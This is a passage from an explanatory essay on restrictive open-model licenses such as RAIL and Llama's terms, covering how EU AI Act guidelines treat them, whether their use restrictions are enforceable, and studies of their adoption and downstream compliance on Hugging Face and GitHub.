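Paragraph 84 allows some use restrictions, which paragraph 80 seems to forbid. A license must "generally permit use for any purpose," but it may include specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict use in applications or domains where it would pose a significant risk to "public safety, security, or fundamental rights." The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

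Paragraphs 80 and 84 are hard to reconcile. A safety clause in a copyright license uses intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with a model, and it has nothing to do with attribution or redistribution. Paragraph 84 isn't worded as an exception to paragraph 80, although only that reading gives both some effect. Orrick notes that the allowance was missing from the Commission's original draft, so it may fit poorly because it was added late.

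Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) tells developers that acceptable use restrictions disqualify a license under paragraph 83 of the EU guidance, though that paragraph doesn't mention acceptable use policies. It then says that paragraph 84 may permit some of these restrictions.

The Commission's reasons for the exemption suggest why it might treat safety restrictions more leniently than commercial ones. One reason is that open models help research and economic growth, which a ban on commercial use would obstruct. The other is that publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already provides much of the transparency that the required documentation is meant to provide, and a ban on using the model to predict crimes would leave that information public.

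The Commission was deciding who must file certain documents, so its guidelines do not change what OSI or the FSF means by its own terms. A license could meet the Commission's criteria and still fail the Open Source AI Definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's pages show no amendment to the July 2025 text. Neither OSI nor the FSF appears to have responded publicly to paragraph 84, which departs from the rule they both defend.

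### How RAIL clauses and Llama's threshold would fare

Suppose a developer released a new general-purpose model with some of the terms in BLOOM's or Llama's license. The two standards would probably treat them like this:

| Clause | Open Source AI Definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: companies with more than 700 million monthly users need permission | Fails | Fails |
| BLOOM: no generating information for law enforcement or asylum processes | Fails | Possibly allowed |
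| BLOOM: no medical advice | Fails | Doubtful |
| BLOOM: no use that breaks applicable law | Probably fails | Doubtful |

Llama's threshold is easy to classify because it closely matches an example in paragraph 83. Hugging Face's guide lists a small Llama 3 model as not exempt.

The law enforcement clause has the best chance of the three from BLOOM, because it concerns a domain where a bad prediction could deprive someone of their liberty or their right to asylum. But its breadth is a problem, since it covers any information generated for processes such as law enforcement and asylum, which might include a translated form. A ban limited to predictions about people would be easier to call proportionate.

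A restriction on medical advice is harder to justify under paragraph 84. Orrick's summary of the paragraph mentions health, but the paragraph itself does not, so the developer would have to argue that bad medical advice threatens public safety. The clause also makes no exception for hospitals that have tested the model. Offering them separate licenses might not help, because paragraph 83 disqualifies licenses that require separate commercial licenses for specific uses.

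The clause about applicable law restricts users the least, but it fits paragraph 84 poorly because it is neither specific nor safety-oriented. It covers tax law as well as laws against violence.

A developer who copied BLOOM's whole list of use restrictions would need all 13 to be proportionate. Under paragraph 78, a license that lacks any one of the required rights is not free and open source, so the developer could lose the exemption over a single disproportionate restriction.

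If Meta removed its user threshold, its acceptable use policy would face the same test. Llama 2's restriction on work with critical infrastructure is clearly related to public safety. A military ban might be too, but Meta has exempted the United States and some of its allies. It would have to show that it chose those governments by objective criteria.

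## Do use restrictions prevent harmful uses, and what do they cost?

People who object to use restrictions on principle usually expect them to fail in practice too. They predict that licensors can't enforce the restrictions, that lists of forbidden uses will multiply until users lose track of them, and that the restrictions will mostly burden honest users while bad actors ignore the license. The evidence on enforcement is mostly legal argument, because developers have rarely tried to enforce the restrictions. There is better data on how many models have restrictions and on what happens to those restrictions when people build on the models.

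### Conditions and promises

Some terms in a copyright license are conditions, which means that the license gives permission only to people who obey them. Someone who breaks a condition no longer has permission, so the owner can sue for copyright infringement, even if that person never agreed to the license. Other terms are promises, or covenants. If a promise is broken, the owner can sue under contract law, but only against the person who made it.

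Open source licenses rely on conditions, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, cite a 2008 decision in which a US appeals court enforced an open source license's terms as conditions. In 2010 another appeals court held that breaking a term counts as infringement only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as copying or distribution. RAIL's duty to pass on the restrictions has that connection because it applies when someone distributes the model. A ban on giving medical advice with a copy you already have may lack it, so a court could treat the ban as a promise rather than a condition.

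### Does copyright protect weights?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers have any copyright in weights, at least in the United States. US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and it won't register the output if the machine decided how to carry them out. Similarly, developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

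Copyright protects compiled software, which, like model weights, is a string of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that the two differ because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas training has no human-written original to translate. That is a good distinction, but a judge might care more about the skill that goes into choosing data and methods.

Developers could fall back on copyright in the software that runs the weights, but users can usually switch to other software. Developers could also argue that the weights contain copies of training data they own, but few would want to, because authors suing AI companies make the same argument about their own work.

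If this argument is right, the same applies to copyleft. A developer couldn't use copyright to stop people from giving medical advice with a model, or to make them share modified weights on the same terms.

The remaining way to enforce use restrictions is through contract law. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source, which is probably enough to form a contract. But people often repost models with different terms or none, and someone who downloads such a copy may not have promised anything. Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim, and US courts disagree about when this happens. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on competing with the developer are the most likely to fail. Narrow safety terms, such as a ban on impersonating real people, have a better chance because they concern something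 other than copying.

### A harasser with a modified model

Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company called OtherCorp improves it, and someone uses OtherCorp's version to harass a person online. The license doesn't make clear who can sue. These are the main possibilities:

| Lawsuit | Ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience or OtherCorp against the harasser | Copyright infringement | Copyright probably doesn't protect the weights |
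| OtherCorp against the harasser | Breach of OtherCorp's terms | The harasser must have agreed to them |
| BigScience against the harasser | Breach of OtherCorp's terms | BigScience isn't a party to that agreement |
| The victim against the harasser | Breach of OtherCorp's terms | The victim isn't a party to it either |
| BigScience against OtherCorp | Breach of BigScience's license | Unclear, unless OtherCorp left out the restrictions |

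Mitchell points out that OpenRAIL-M doesn't specify who must be able to enforce the restrictions that OtherCorp passes on. Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract if the parties intended to benefit them. The Software Freedom Conservancy made this argument when it sued Vizio, a TV manufacturer, over source code that it said should have come with the TVs. BigScience or the victim could try it too, though nothing in the license clearly supports it.

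Mitchell also can't tell whether OtherCorp's duty to "require" compliance from its users means writing a clause, threatening violators or taking them to court. Mitchell describes a stronger license that would make users agree to the restrictions, oblige downstream developers to enforce them, and let victims sue. Better drafting could fix these gaps, but it could not create a copyright in the weights or identify an anonymous harasser. The victim may do better under ordinary harassment law.

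### The enforcement record

By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible use term, despite many opportunities. Stable Diffusion's license forbids harassing people, for example, yet many people have used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies that had modified open models to make such images, but under California law, not a license. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, a 2025 paper by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, still described use restrictions as untested in court.

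Cost doesn't fully explain this, since some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies have mixed feelings about winning. Many of them collect training data from websites, sometimes against the sites' terms, and a ruling that strengthened such terms would help the websites sue them. Meta sent takedown requests over unofficial copies of Llama in 2023, but it gave up as the copies spread.

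Companies can enforce use restrictions more easily when they host their models, because they can ban a user from a hosted service but can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. OpenAI, for example, banned the account of a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

Some lawmakers rely on license terms anyway. California's AI Transparency Act says developers must require their licensees to keep a feature that marks output as AI-generated. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed the feature must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the model. A statute might therefore give these terms force that a license alone lacks, although Henderson and Lemley see very little incentive to comply.

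### How many models, and how many lists?

RAIL licenses spread quickly at first. Their share on Hugging Face, measured by license labels, rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and to the 24.0% that McDuff and colleagues found in January 2024. Image generators were the most common type of RAIL-licensed model, because of Stable Diffusion. RAIL ranked second among license families by number of labels but fourth by number of downloads.

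The 2025 follow-up by McDuff and colleagues scanned 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAIL licenses accounted for 12.1% and open source licenses for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed repositories, since fewer than 40% of the total had any license. The paper describes adoption as increasing, and the number of RAIL models did nearly double on these figures, but their share halved.

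The 12.1% figure probably leaves out many models under Llama's and Gemma's terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that a broader category of machine learning licenses covered 19.0% of licensed models in April 2025.

The lists of forbidden uses are similar but not identical. BigScience's license forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others." Llama's policy forbids promoting or facilitating harassment, and Gemma's covers content that "may harm" individuals or groups. A harsh restaurant review is hardly harassment, but it disparages the restaurant and may harm the owner. Someone who built a review-writing tool from all three models would have to read all three sets of terms, and might still not know whether the tool was allowed to write a harsh review.

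To reduce this variation, McDuff and colleagues ran a license generator with 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. People created 308 licenses with it between March 2024 and May 2025. The generator adds more licenses but limits their wording, so a user who knows the 25 clauses can understand any of them quickly. But Meta and Google write their own terms, and many people build on their models.

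### Vague wording and clashes with other licenses

Lawyers disagree about how much vagueness matters. Kate Downing, who writes about open source law, questioned whether ethically motivated license terms are enforceable. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replied by asking what legal rule would make vague terms ineffective. Courts often have to interpret vague contracts, so a vague clause may be more likely to make a lawsuit unpredictable than to be void. That unpredictability mostly affects careful users, such as companies whose lawyers will avoid anything that might count as disparagement, because harassers are unlikely to read the clause.

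Use restrictions also conflict with the GPL, which forbids adding restrictions. A developer who builds on GPL code may therefore be unable to release the result under an OpenRAIL license, as McDuff and colleagues acknowledge. Developers can often avoid the problem by restricting only the weights, as BigScience did, but nearly half of the licenses made with the generator restricted source code.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights unconditionally and lists all the conditions on redistribution, which leaves no room for an acceptable use policy. A developer who labels a model Apache 2.0 and then adds a list of forbidden uses gives users two contradictory documents.

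### What happens to the restrictions downstream

Jewitt and colleagues traced restricted models into the software built with them. They selected 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python code that named them, and checked that the code called the model. They then compared each project's license with the model's and counted 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project as violations. In most of these, the model had a machine learning license and the project had a permissive one, such as MIT. When the model had a machine learning license, only 0.4% of projects kept one, compared with 25.3% when the model had a copyleft license.

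These numbers probably overstate the number of breaches. A project may put its own code under a different license if it includes the model's terms. A project that downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it might not be distributing the model. The violation rate also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licenses are compatible. Under the European Commission's rules it was 3.2%, although Jewitt and colleagues argue that those rules don't account for the special terms of AI licenses. Comparing licenses also can't show whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose.

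Developers neglect even the notices that permissive licenses require. Jewitt (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 5.75% of applications preserved compliant notices from the models they used. This suggests that many developers who drop RAIL terms do so because they are careless about licenses, not because they object to use restrictions.

Restrictions can also disappear when people modify a model and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) followed families of models on Hugging Face and found that licenses tend to drift from restrictive ones, such as Gemma's, Llama's and OpenRAIL, to permissive and copyleft ones. A standard permissive license, such as MIT, doesn't contain the use restrictions that RAIL requires distributors to keep. If OtherCorp published its model under MIT alone, the harasser would have made no promise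 about harassment, and OtherCorp would have no contract claim.

### Who bears the cost?

Restrictions can change behavior without a lawsuit. Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat deters people who read the terms and know that someone could find them and hold them to account. Anonymous harassers mostly don't fit that description, but companies with lawyers do. IBM, for example, took the line "Good, not Evil" seriously enough to ask for an exception.

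This helps RAIL's defenders more than it may seem to, because some of BLOOM's restrictions concern institutions, such as police forces that want to predict crimes. An institution with lawyers and a reputation to protect might avoid a model whose license forbids its plans, even if the ban would fail in court. Henderson and Lemley accept that license terms can influence people in this way, citing the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should honor contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. But the police force can pick another model. Most licensed models on Hugging Face have open source licenses, so a restriction prevents a use only if the alternatives are noticeably worse.

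The same caution burdens legitimate users. A hospital that has tested BLOOM and found it reliable is likely to avoid it after reading the license. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users from intentionally circumventing the model's safety measures. Henderson and Lemley note that the terms have no exception for good-faith research, although researchers test safety measures by trying to get around them. Some researchers say that such terms discourage their work. Use restrictions also burden other developers. Dolma, a training dataset, first had a license with use restrictions. According to McDuff and colleagues, switching to an open license made it possible to release the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

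The objectors are probably right that use restrictions mostly burden law-abiding users. But law-abiding users cause some of the harms that RAIL licenses are meant to prevent, and in those cases the licenses are intended to restrict them.

Supporters often claim only that the licenses set norms. The RAIL Initiative describes them as designed to encourage responsible use, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that they can express ethical commitments but can't govern downstream harms on their own. McDuff and colleagues go further and call for tools to detect violations, but they concede that such tools are "severely lacking," because a code scanner may show that a project uses a RAIL model but not what the project does with it. They suggest public reporting of suspected violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks that identify its output.

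These tools would work best for harms that happen in public, such as disinformation. A licensor would need to monitor users' own computers to detect a police force's internal crime predictions, and many users would mind that monitoring more than the restriction itself.

### Which developers restrict use?

Developers were divided over use restrictions in May 2025. Besides Llama and Gemma, McDuff and colleagues list Falcon, MiniMax-01 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large among the models with use restrictions. They list the Mistral, Qwen, Granite and Phi families among those with open source licenses. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but later released R1 under the MIT license. Stable Diffusion went from use restrictions to an open source license and then back to restrictions. Microsoft released the Phi weights under an open source license but asked users, in accompanying guidance, to think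 carefully about high-risk uses.

Restrictions remained common in 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that 17.8% of the models it examined had custom licenses with acceptable use terms, such as the Llama, DeepSeek and RAIL licenses. Another 3.4% were Gemma models, which had a separate use policy.
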